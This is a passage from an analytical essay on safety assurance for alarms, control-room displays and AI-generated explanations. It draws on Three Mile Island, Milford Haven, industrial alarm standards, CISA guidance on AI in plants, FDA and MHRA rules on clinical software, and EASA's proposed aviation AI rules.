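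The Mobi also had a larger problem with false alarms about blocked tubing, which suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). The alarm accurately reported what the pump had detected, but the detection was wrong, so clearer wording would not have fixed the problem.

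Stopping a radiotherapy beam is usually the safe choice because the patient can come back another day, but someone who depends on a pump for insulin can't wait that long. Tandem promised a software update for the t:slim X2 that would detect a failing speaker earlier and add persistent vibration alerts, so that users could still get a warning from a pump with no sound.

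## Three Mile Island and after: plant protection, control-room displays and language-model assistants

Control rooms in nuclear and chemical plants more often have too many alarms than too few, and operators must work out what is happening inside equipment they can't see. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators asked nuclear plants to add a computer display summarising the state of the reactor, but operators had to be able to manage without it. That condition matters again now that vendors are building AI into control-room products.

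### A light that reported a command

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed.

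Emergency pumps had started automatically and could push in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the operators saw a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. Worried that the system would fill completely, they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The relief valve was at the top of the pressurizer, so water could rise in the tank while the reactor was running short of water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods.

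The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open. The automatic protection system had correctly started the pumps, and the operators overrode it because of what they read on the instruments.

A correct light would probably have ended the leak much sooner, since the operators could have shut a block valve in the same line. It might not have stopped them from cutting back the emergency pumps. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because of the rising water level. The reactor was at only 9% power, and they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences. The manufacturer and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission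 (NRC) both investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC's *Task II.D* called for any design changes needed to give a positive indication of valve position. A switch on the valve or a flow sensor in the discharge pipe can provide this. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* makes the general point that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for valve position. The command is still worth displaying next to the measured position because a mismatch suggests a stuck valve. The signallers on the Cambrian line lacked a similar comparison.

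### A hundred alarms and a late printer

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the plant, had recognised this danger but never resolved it. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off scale.

At Three Mile Island, a computer printed a log of the alarms, but the printer fell hours behind and at one point jammed. If 30 lines arrive each minute and a printer prints only 10, an hour of alarms takes three hours to print, and the last line comes out two hours late. Even if each line is correct, an operator who takes it as current will be responding to an earlier state of the plant.

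A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. An additional alarm would therefore have been easy to overlook.

One of the investigators' best sources of evidence was a temporary data recorder that Babcock & Wilcox had installed during plant startup and never removed. The NRC did not require such a recorder, so it was luck that the investigators had one. It preserved a large amount of information that helped them reconstruct the accident.

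### A display that operators had to be able to do without

The NRC's main remedy for the scattered instruments was the *safety parameter display*, a screen that brings together the few measurements operators need to judge whether the plant is safe. *Interactive Simulator Evaluation for CRT-Generated Displays* (Blackman and Gilmore, 1984) lists the functions the display covers: controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core, keeping the cooling system intact, controlling radioactivity, and keeping the containment building intact.

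The NRC's 1982 requirements let plants build this display to a lower standard than the protection system. The display did not have to keep working after a single failure or pass the qualification tests for safety equipment. But plants had to isolate it from the safety systems, and write procedures and train operators to handle accidents with and without it.

Electrical isolation matters because the display often reads the same sensors as the protection system. Without isolation, a short circuit in the display computer could distort a sensor's signal and perhaps stop the reactor from shutting down when it should. One common type of isolator converts the signal to light and then to electricity again, so no current can flow back from the display.

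An isolated display can still mislead the people who read it. Operators trained to work without the display know where to find the same measurements on qualified instruments, so they can carry on if the screen goes blank and check any number that looks odd. A crew that had used only the summary would struggle to do either, so the lower standard for the display is reasonable only as long as operators keep this skill.

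The benefit of the display was less clear. Blackman and Gilmore tested operators from a research reactor in Idaho on six simulated faults, including a ruptured steam generator tube and a stuck-open valve. All the operators used a touch-screen control panel, and some also had one of four safety displays: a star-shaped plot, bars, meters, or a map of pressure against temperature. The researchers measured how far the safety variables strayed, how long they stayed outside their limits, and how well the operators' actions matched a good response.

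The operators did better with the control panel alone. The researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from this result because their panel, unlike control rooms of the time, already put all the necessary readings on one screen and was itself a kind of safety display. The researchers could not say why the second screen had hurt performance, but suggested that operators may have had to divide their attention or may have lacked experience with the displays.

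The result provides little evidence about whether a summary would have helped at Three Mile Island, where the readings were scattered. It may be more relevant to a language-model assistant, because a modern control room already has integrated screens and the assistant would give operators one more thing to read.

### Separating the trip from the screen

Chemical plants, refineries and similar sites follow IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508. The standard covers the *safety instrumented system*, meaning the sensors, logic and valves that bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong.

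Suppose an ordinary controller keeps a tank 60% full. At 80% an alarm prompts the operator to act, and at 95% the safety instrumented system closes an inlet valve. The safety system has its own level sensor, computer and valve, so it can still stop the flow if the ordinary controller crashes with the inlet open.

IEC 61511 requires this kind of separation unless the ordinary control system also meets the standard. The safety system and the ordinary control system can exchange data as long as this can't compromise the safety function. Operators therefore often see data from both on the same screen, which is usually part of the ordinary control system.

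The easiest link to defend carries data only from the safety system to the screen. A *data diode* does this in hardware, with a transmitter on the safety side, a receiver on the screen side and no return path. Some plants need a return path so that operators can reset the system after a trip or bypass a sensor during maintenance. Designers can use an isolated two-way link for this, but they have to restrict what the screen can change and show that a failed link does not prevent a trip. Bypasses need particular care because a single command from the less assured side can switch off a protection. A physical key switch is one way to control them.

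The alarm at 80% doesn't have the same independence. If the ordinary level sensor sticks at 60%, the controller will keep filling the tank and the alarm won't sound. Under IEC 61511, a safety case can claim a risk reduction of at most a factor of 10 for a protection in the ordinary control system. An operator's response to an alarm on that system is a credited human check and must fit within this limit.

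### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales. About five hours later, an explosion injured 26 people. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* explains that pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had shut, although the control system showed it as open. The vessel filled, and the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system to the flare, which was not designed for it. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour.

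The false valve indication resembled the one at Three Mile Island, but here the operators had hours to notice that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it. Comparing the two flows would have revealed this whatever the valve indicator showed. The screens lacked a suitable overview of the process, and there were far too many alarms. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

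HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, an unassessed modification to the plant, and poor maintenance. Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion, but they would have given the operators a better chance of seeing why the vessel was filling.

The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 now set out how to manage alarms throughout the life of a plant. An alarm must indicate a problem that needs a timely response from the operator. If the operator has nothing to do, the event can go in a log. For each alarm, engineers record the likely cause, the right response, the time available and the consequence of doing nothing, and use these to set its priority. ISA-18.2 also recommends targets for each operator's workstation:

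| Measure | Target | Accident for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | About 1, with 2 as the manageable limit | |
| Peak alarms in 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | Milford Haven: about 125 per operator |
| Alarms that stay active for more than a day | Fewer than 5 | Three Mile Island: at least 52 lit at any time |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | |

The comparison for Three Mile Island is rough, because the testimony doesn't establish how long each alarm had been lit.

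Plants can often meet the target for average alarm rate by removing alarms that never needed a response. Alarm floods are harder to prevent because most of the alarms in them may be genuine. If a pump stops, the flow, pressure and temperature downstream may each set off an alarm. Engineers can program the system to hide those alarms whenever the pump has stopped, but they have to write the rule in advance, document it and keep a record of what the system hides. A language model seems attractive because it could summarise a flood that nobody had written a rule for.

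### What the agencies advise about AI

The most direct official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is voluntary and applies to operational technology, meaning the computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

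CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because AI can invent plausible but false information that could lead operators to run a plant unsafely. This concern applies to a model that only advises people as well as to one that controls a valve.

The agencies sort the uses of AI by level, from the equipment itself up to the company's office network:

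| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Sensors, valves, local controllers | Supplying training data; small predictive models that spot anomalies |
| 2 | Control systems and operators' screens for one process | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance; recommendations to support operators' decisions |
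| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows; analysis of exported plant data |

CISA says language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, but this is not a ban on using them elsewhere. For AI that actively controls equipment, the agencies want a person involved and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

They also prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network and give the AI no standing access back into it. This protects the equipment if an attacker takes over the AI system, but like partitioning, it doesn't stop an operator from acting on a wrong summary.

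The agencies encourage plants to explore tools that make AI decisions easier to understand, but call it an open question whether such tools are good enough for operational technology. They also suggest that operators request clear documentation of how the AI reached its output. With a language model this could be weak protection, since the documentation may be more generated text with the same faults. Their stronger advice is to train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and the operators' own senses.

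CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI could lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and could miss critical information that the AI has missed. They recommend training and clear procedures. The NRC's rule for the safety parameter display was more concrete, because it required plants to train operators to handle accidents without the display. Plants could adapt the rule to a language model by running some drills with the assistant switched off and others in which it confidently gives the wrong cause of an accident. The second kind would be more realistic, because operators can easily tell when the assistant is off.

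### Whether summarising alarms is a safety decision

A vendor could argue that a summary doesn't make any decisions, because the safety instrumented system still trips the plant, the full alarm list is still on another screen, and the operator chooses what to do. This argument is fairly good if the operator has plenty of time and also reads the list.

Access to the full alarm list is a much weaker safeguard during an alarm flood, which is when a summary would be most useful. A model that reduces 275 alarms to five lines has to leave some out. If the operators are too busy to read the list, leaving out an alarm has almost the same effect as suppressing it. The alarm standards require engineers to justify and document suppression in advance, whereas the model would omit alarms in real time by an unwritten rule. Grouping alarms under a supposed cause is riskier still, because the cause determines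 which procedure the operator opens.

Without a summary, two people facing an alarm every 2.4 seconds will miss most of the alarms, so a summary that is occasionally wrong could still be a large improvement. The summary should be judged by whether it is good enough for the job that the safety case gives the operator.

Suppose the safety case claims the full factor of 10 for an operator's response to one alarm. The response may then fail at most 10% of the time. Assume that an operator who sees the alarm in the summary still fails 5% of the time, and that an operator who doesn't see it there always fails. If *s* is the share of summaries that omit the alarm:

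*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.05 ≤ 0.10

This gives *s* ≤ 5.3%, so the model could omit the alarm in at most about one flood in 19. By the sampling rule given earlier, about 57 summaries without an omission would support that limit with 95% confidence. That is a small number, but realistic test cases would be hard to find because serious floods are rare and seldom alike. The calculation also leaves out sensor and alarm failures. A flood that leads the model to omit the alarm may well confuse the operator too, in which case the 5% would be too low.

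Summarising is therefore, in practice, a safety decision whenever the safety case relies on the operator noticing an alarm and the operator relies on the summary to notice it. Designers can avoid this by displaying the credited alarms without passing them through the model. A plant with 12 such alarms could give each one a fixed light on a separate panel, driven directly by the alarm signal. The model could then summarise the rest, and a bad summary would mostly waste the operator's time. It could still draw attention away from the panel, so designers would have to test the panel and the summary together.

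### Bounding a number and bounding a sentence

Engineers have made more progress on limiting a language model's errors when its output is a number. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes an arrangement in which the model acts as a slow supervisor, adjusting a target or limit every few seconds or minutes. A safety filter checks the model's output before it reaches a fast, certified controller, which keeps the equipment stable.

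The error in the controller's command then has a limit:

error in the command ≤ *L* × error in the model's output

Here *L* measures the controller's sensitivity to the number it receives. If the model sets a temperature target 5 degrees too high and the controller opens a valve by at most 2 percentage points per degree, the valve command is at most 10 percentage points off. The equipment stays near its intended state if it can tolerate a disturbance of that size and the model's errors are usually small. Du and Chan present this as a design template, not a theorem. They consider the widespread lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem, and report that more capable models often have weaker formal assurance.

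No comparable *L* exists for a sentence that an operator reads, because one missing "not" may reverse what the operator does. If the model fails to answer, the controller in the survey's framework keeps the last number, which may be fine for a temperature target. But a summary left on the screen is misleading, like a line from the late printer at Three Mile Island, so the display should remove it or mark its age prominently.

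### Standards still catching up

CISA and its partners note that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that industrial plants require. The closest fit in functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and the IEC have been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to add requirements.

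The 2024 report classifies AI partly by whether it is inside a safety system, outside it but still able to affect safety indirectly, or segregated well enough to have no effect on safety. A model that summarises alarms on an office network behind a data diode belongs in the second category if operators act on its summaries, even though it might look completely segregated on a wiring diagram.

Simulator tests could help show which description fits a particular assistant. Blackman and Gilmore scored the plant's state and the operators' actions rather than only asking whether people liked the display. The same method could compare crews using an alarm list alone, a list with accurate summaries, and a list with summaries that sometimes omit the important alarm. If crews do no worse with the faulty summaries than with the list alone, they are probably still reading the list.

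## The US rule that exempts clinical software a doctor can check

In the United States, the quality of clinical software's explanations can determine whether the law treats the software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 created this rule by adding section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under section 520(o)(1)(E), software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria. Its developer can then sell it without FDA review and without following the agency's rules on developing device software and reporting injuries.

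The FDA explains how it interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it published on 6 January and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction. Developers can use this guidance to judge when the agency is likely to intervene, though it is not binding.

### The four criteria

To escape regulation, the software must meet all four:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
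2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support a health professional, or give them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

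The first two criteria sort software by its inputs. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device however well it explains its output. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

The third criterion rules out software for patients. The FDA also reads it as ruling out software that gives one specific answer instead of options, so a developer seemed to need a list even when only one treatment made sense. The agency has kept its reading but now applies *enforcement discretion* if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA does not define how a developer should decide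 that only one option is appropriate.

### What the software should disclose

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends disclosing:

- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is meant for
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data used and the results of clinical studies
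- the relevant facts about the individual patient, and anything unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values

The first three items can go in the labelling, which a doctor may have read months ago or not at all. Only the fourth has to appear with the recommendation. The FDA wants the most useful information first, with more detail available, so doctors aren't overloaded. It expects an adequate explanation even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary.

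One of the agency's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure. It names the guidelines it follows, describes how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria, and flags any expected information that was missing from the record. A doctor can repeat that reasoning. For example, if a guideline recommends a treatment when a test result is below 15 and the patient's result is 12, the doctor can confirm the match in seconds.

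### The same calculation, regulated or not

Two other examples show that whether software counts as a device can depend on the explanation it gives the doctor. In the first, software ranks approved cancer drugs by analysing the outcomes of clinical studies together with the patient's diagnosis and demographic details. It gives the doctor the full study reports and shows which studies match the patient most closely. The FDA does not consider it a device. In the second, software ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies or the warnings on the drug labels. The FDA considers it a device and gives the missing explanation as its only reason.

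The developer of the depression software could therefore make it exempt from FDA regulation by supplying those details, without changing how it ranks the treatments. The FDA would then not check the ranking code before sale, even if it had a bug.

In aviation and industry, engineers usually look for a good reason to hold the explanation layer to a lower standard than the authoritative computation. The US rule instead exempts the computation from formal assurance if the explanation is good enough, and relies on the doctor to catch the errors that reviews and tests would otherwise have to find.

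The FDA's examples also show the limits of this approach:

| Software the FDA leaves alone | Similar software it regulates | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks cancer drugs and supplies the full studies | Ranks depression treatments without the full studies | The stated basis |
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | The time available |
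| Suggests a care pathway for chronic back pain | Suggests one for acute back pain after an injury | The time available |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image | The input |

The heart, back-pain and radiology software in the left-hand column falls under enforcement discretion, because it gives a single recommendation.

### Why urgent uses fail

The FDA considers a doctor in an emergency unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also says that urgency increases *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to miss what it omits, because of too little checking. Software that detects sepsis or a stroke from a patient's records and raises an alarm is therefore a device, even if it clearly lists its reasons.

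The FDA reasonably allows urgent advice, provided that someone assures the computation when the user cannot check it.

The boundary between time-critical decisions and others is harder to defend. According to Covington, the FDA did not answer earlier questions about when a decision counts as time-critical. The January guidance only moved the restriction from the third criterion to the fourth, with little practical effect. Software that predicts a heart failure patient's admission to hospital from daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure readings counts as time-critical, but software that suggests an office visit or a scan based on a lung patient's daily step count does not.

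Doctors can also be short of time when the decision is not urgent. A doctor who received 40 recommendations in a shift and needed three minutes to review the basis of each would spend two hours on review. The FDA expects the intended user to have enough time for this. A developer can say in the labelling that the user will have enough time, but doesn't control how many patients a clinic books.

### Who checks the radiology summary

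The radiology pair in the table deals most directly with generated explanations. The first product uses a radiologist's written findings about an image to draft a summary for the patient's report, which can include a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A health professional should review, revise and finalise the draft. The FDA regulates the software if it also analyses the image to produce the findings or take measurements, or if the diagnostic recommendation draws on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. The second condition could be a problem for a language model that answers from its training data.

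This division makes sense if the main danger is misreading the image, but a summary can also introduce a dangerous error into a correct reading. Suppose the radiologist writes "6 mm nodule, not seen on the scan two years ago" and the draft includes only "6 mm nodule". Every word in the draft is true, but the doctor who receives it won't know that the nodule is new. Language models sometimes drop or change facts when they rewrite a correct text.

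The radiologist who saw the image and wrote the findings is the best person to catch an omission in the draft. To find one, they have to compare the draft with their own notes, and a fluent draft gives them little reason to do so. The FDA asks for review by "an HCP" (health care professional), a term that covers many licensed occupations. It does not require the reviewer to be the person who wrote the findings, so the reviewer could be another doctor who sees only the draft and cannot tell what is missing.

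For software under enforcement discretion, the professional who signs the report may be the only person outside the company who checks the summary. A hospital could cheaply improve this check by showing the findings and the draft side by side and marking any finding missing from the draft. Separate software should do the marking, for the same reason that the Cambrian signallers needed a separate source of data.

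### Mixed products and simple displays

Many products combine regulated and unregulated functions. Section 520(o)(2) bars the FDA from regulating an exempt function as a device just because it shares a product with a regulated one. When the agency reviews the regulated function, however, it may assess how the exempt function affects that function. In its guidance on multiple-function products, the FDA explains its approach and encourages developers to keep the functions separate in the design.

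Suppose a hospital program lists relevant guidelines and also calculates drug doses from a continuous signal, which makes the dose function a device. If the guideline function can use up the computer's memory or change the patient's recorded weight, the FDA can examine how that affects the dose. Partitioning would deal with that interference, but a nurse could still override a correct dose because of a wrong guideline.

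Another part of section 520(o) exempts software that only transfers, stores, converts or displays medical device data. The FDA calls such products *medical device data systems*. The exemption does not apply if the software interprets or analyses the data, for example by generating an alarm for a patient who needs watching.

A ward screen that copies a rate of 1.0 mg per hour from an infusion pump would normally be exempt, unlike the pump's own screen, which is part of the pump. If a fault makes the ward screen show 10, a nurse could act on the wrong rate. Aviation regulators would grade the display by the harm such an error could cause, whereas the American medical exemption depends on what the software is intended to do with the data. It is also unclear whether a paraphrase counts as a change of format or an interpretation. Turning "1.0" into "the pump is delivering 1.0 mg per hour" looks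 like a change of format, but adding "because the kidneys are weak" is an interpretation unless the pump supplied that reason.

### The case for relying on the doctor

Doctors already use textbooks and guidelines that no device regulator has approved. Software that matches a guideline to a patient's record saves doctors from doing this by hand, and they can examine the patient, which the software can't. Exempting such software gets useful tools to clinics sooner and lets developers correct them without asking a regulator. The exemption also gives developers a commercial reason to disclose how their products work.

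According to Covington, critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions that the law arguably did not contain, and that this held back innovation. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the 2026 version as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, though Covington does not consider it a fundamental change.

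Doctors also don't need to see inside the software if they can establish for themselves that its advice suits the patient. A doctor who reads the relevant trial and agrees with the treatment has a sound reason to prescribe it, whatever made the software suggest it.

### The case against

That answer works only if the disclosed basis is enough to judge the advice. Leaving aside errors that a doctor would recognise without any explanation:

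share of errors caught = share that the stated basis reveals × share of those that the doctor notices

Suppose the software gives 20 wrong recommendations in every 1,000. If the stated basis reveals 60% of the errors and the doctor notices half of those, the doctor catches 6 and misses 14. Even a doctor who noticed every error the basis revealed would miss 8. A doctor might notice from the patient's details that a test result is missing, but a bug that gives too much weight to small studies would not change the plain-language description.

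The FDA also does not ask developers to test whether the basis the software gives for a recommendation is the one it actually used. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the inputs, rules and result of the computation it describes. Software could attribute a recommendation to a patient's high blood pressure when the algorithm had responded mainly to age. The doctor would find the high reading in the record and accept the reason. This may not harm that patient, but the doctor would expect the same advice for a younger patient with the same blood pressure and might not understand why it changed.

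Developers could test whether a stated reason affects the recommendation by changing the factor the software cites and running the case again. If the software cites abnormal blood pressure, and the recommendation stays the same when the reading is changed to normal, the stated reason is at best incomplete. Developers could automate this test across thousands of past cases. Two factors may each be enough to produce the same recommendation, which limits what the test can show, but it would catch a reason that never makes any difference.

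Another gap is usability testing, which the FDA says developers may need "in some cases" to find out whether they meet the fourth criterion. The usability standard for medical devices requires such evidence even for a warning, so it is odd to ask for less when the whole exemption depends on the user's understanding. The law is based on the assumption that explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

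The rule is easiest to justify for software that applies a published guideline to a handful of facts, because a doctor can reproduce the result. The justification is much weaker for a statistical model whose "basis" is a description of its training data and a few influential factors.

### Britain's narrower exemption

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), reaches a similar result for summaries on different grounds. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) covers AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write them up. A scribe that only drafts a summary or letter for a clinician to review is not a medical device, but one that suggests diagnoses is. The MHRA notes that its example of a scribe that suggests diagnoses shows little or none of its reasoning, so the clinician has to rely on the output. The MHRA does not say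 that showing the reasoning would exempt the product.

Whether a scribe product is a medical device also depends on what its manufacturer claims. If two products work identically but one is advertised as software that "guides diagnosis", that one is a device. A general disclaimer does not undo such a claim. The MHRA also calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction and wants manufacturers to address hazards such as invented facts through design first.

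The Royal College of Physicians objected that scribe software does more than transcribe, because it also selects what is important enough to include. It warned that clinicians and hospitals would bear more of the responsibility for omissions. Suppliers had previously needed to register a scribe in the lowest device class to join an NHS list. The college's technical argument is convincing, because selecting facts is a judgement. But registration alone might not have helped much, because manufacturers themselves declare that their products belong in the lowest class.

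The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up, criticised that system of self-declaration in its report of 10 September 2026. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and more oversight of some products that companies now register themselves. It also recommends contracts that divide responsibility between manufacturers and healthcare providers, so that frontline staff don't carry all of it.

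The commission's main remedy is monitoring. New AI models would start under close supervision, and regulators would follow their performance for as long as they were in use. This could reveal errors that no doctor would spot in a single case. But the proposal covers AI-enabled medical devices, so a scribe outside that definition would not be monitored either.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) promises draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, a consultation in 2027 on which products count as devices and how to classify them, and a full timetable by spring 2027.

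### Europe regulates the explanation as well

The European Union has no equivalent of the fourth criterion, so letting a doctor review the software's reasoning does not exempt the software from regulation. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is generally in class IIa or higher, and an outside body must assess it. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause.

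The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The design must allow human oversight, and the overseers must be able to disregard the output and remain aware of automation bias. Under the US rule, a good explanation can replace regulation of the computation, whereas the EU requires both.

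These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a reform that would keep medical devices under the Act but postpone the high-risk duties to August 2028 at the latest. The reform would also let the Commission grant some exemptions later, to avoid regulating devices twice. Simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves are not in the high-risk group.

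### Generative AI in October 2026

The FDA's January guidance mentions AI only as one of the methods a developer might have to describe, and does not explain how a chatbot for doctors could meet the fourth criterion. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with comments due by 19 October. The paper suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools assess physicians, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

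RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* quotes the FDA as accepting that the range of possible inputs and outputs "may be too large" for traditional testing to be practical. This also weakens the exemption, because if the developer can't test a representative range of outputs, a doctor learns less about a particular answer from a general description of how the software was validated.

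FDA and MHRA officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at The MedTech Conference in Boston on 20 October, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Jessica Paulsen, the MHRA's deputy director for AI and software, said in a statement for the conference that Britain was "moving from policy into practice". *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026) also quotes her as supporting close collaboration with the FDA. Both agencies' plans emphasize monitoring products after release, when doctors' corrections could become useful evidence. If hospitals recorded each draft alongside the version the doctor signed, regulators could count how often doctors changed the text. They would still need independent reviews of a sample, because an unchanged draft may be correct, or the doctor may not have read it carefully.

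## Europe's proposed aviation rules for AI that explains itself to crews

EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, is writing rules that would require manufacturers to design and test the explanations that AI gives to pilots and air traffic controllers. Manufacturers would still have to assure the computation itself, whereas in the United States a good explanation can exempt clinical software from that requirement.

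EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, lists the two main texts, both of which are still proposals. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, is the first step towards binding rules and responds to the EU's AI Act. Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's AI Concept Paper, published on 3 June 2026, is guidance on what the agency expects and covers more kinds of AI than the NPA.

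### Why DO-178C does not fit learned software

At its stricter levels, DO-178C requires developers to trace in both directions between requirements and code. Suppose a display must show "LOW FUEL" when less than 1,500 kg remains. Engineers trace that requirement to the lines of code that make the comparison, and to tests just above and below 1,500 kg. They also trace each line of code back to the requirement it serves, which exposes code that no requirement calls for, such as a forgotten test mode that hides the warning.

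Suppose a neural network has learned from past flights to predict whether an aircraft will land with enough fuel. Its predictions depend on perhaps 500,000 numerical weights. Nobody chose any one of them to meet a requirement, and changing one might slightly alter thousands of predictions. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that such a network has no detailed design to trace, because the requirements specify neither the training process nor the weights, which together take the place of source code.

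The paper also says, less convincingly, that neural networks break DO-178C's assumption that the same input always gives the same output. A network with fixed weights normally repeats its answers, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. The difficulty is that the network can give the same wrong answer every time, and reading the code won't show why.

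### Assuring the learning

EASA's replacement is *learning assurance*, which means collecting evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers first define the *operational design domain*, the conditions the model must handle, such as aircraft types, altitudes and weather. They gather data that represent those conditions, train the model on the ground, and test it on data not used in training. They then move the model to the aircraft's computer and check that its behaviour has not changed.

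The developer cannot trace the model's output to a specific rule, but can partly make up for this by showing that the model was working within its operational design domain, the conditions it was built and tested for.

EASA's 2024 guidance also asks for a measurable limit on how much worse the model could perform on new cases. One textbook limit, which EASA does not prescribe, applies to a fixed model tested on *n* independent, representative cases:

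true error rate ≤ error rate in the test + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2*n*)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. If a model makes 100 errors in 10,000 tests and δ is 5%, the true error rate is at most 1% + 1.2% = 2.2%. Four times as many tests would halve the 1.2% margin. But the limit is unreliable if the tests leave out the conditions that crews meet in an emergency, so the rules on data matter as much as the number of tests.

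According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA plans at first to accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and to exclude them from components that need level A or B. Developers also will not be able to claim a lower level on the grounds that the learned part is a small piece of a larger system.

### Authority and severity

EASA sorts AI by how much authority passes from the human to the machine. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes the sublevels:

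| AI level | What the AI does | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No link to a decision |
| 1A | Improves what a person perceives | The person decides |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | The person decides |
| 2A | Acts automatically to help the user reach a goal | The person can override it |
| 2B | Works with the user as a team towards a shared goal | The person can override it and remains mainly responsible |
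| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | A person at a distance can step in when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | No person is involved |

Explanation layers rank low on this scale. A language model that told a crew why the autopilot had disconnected would be at level 1A, and one that also suggested a checklist would be at 1B. But a system's authority is a poor guide to the harm its explanations can do, as false attitude displays show.

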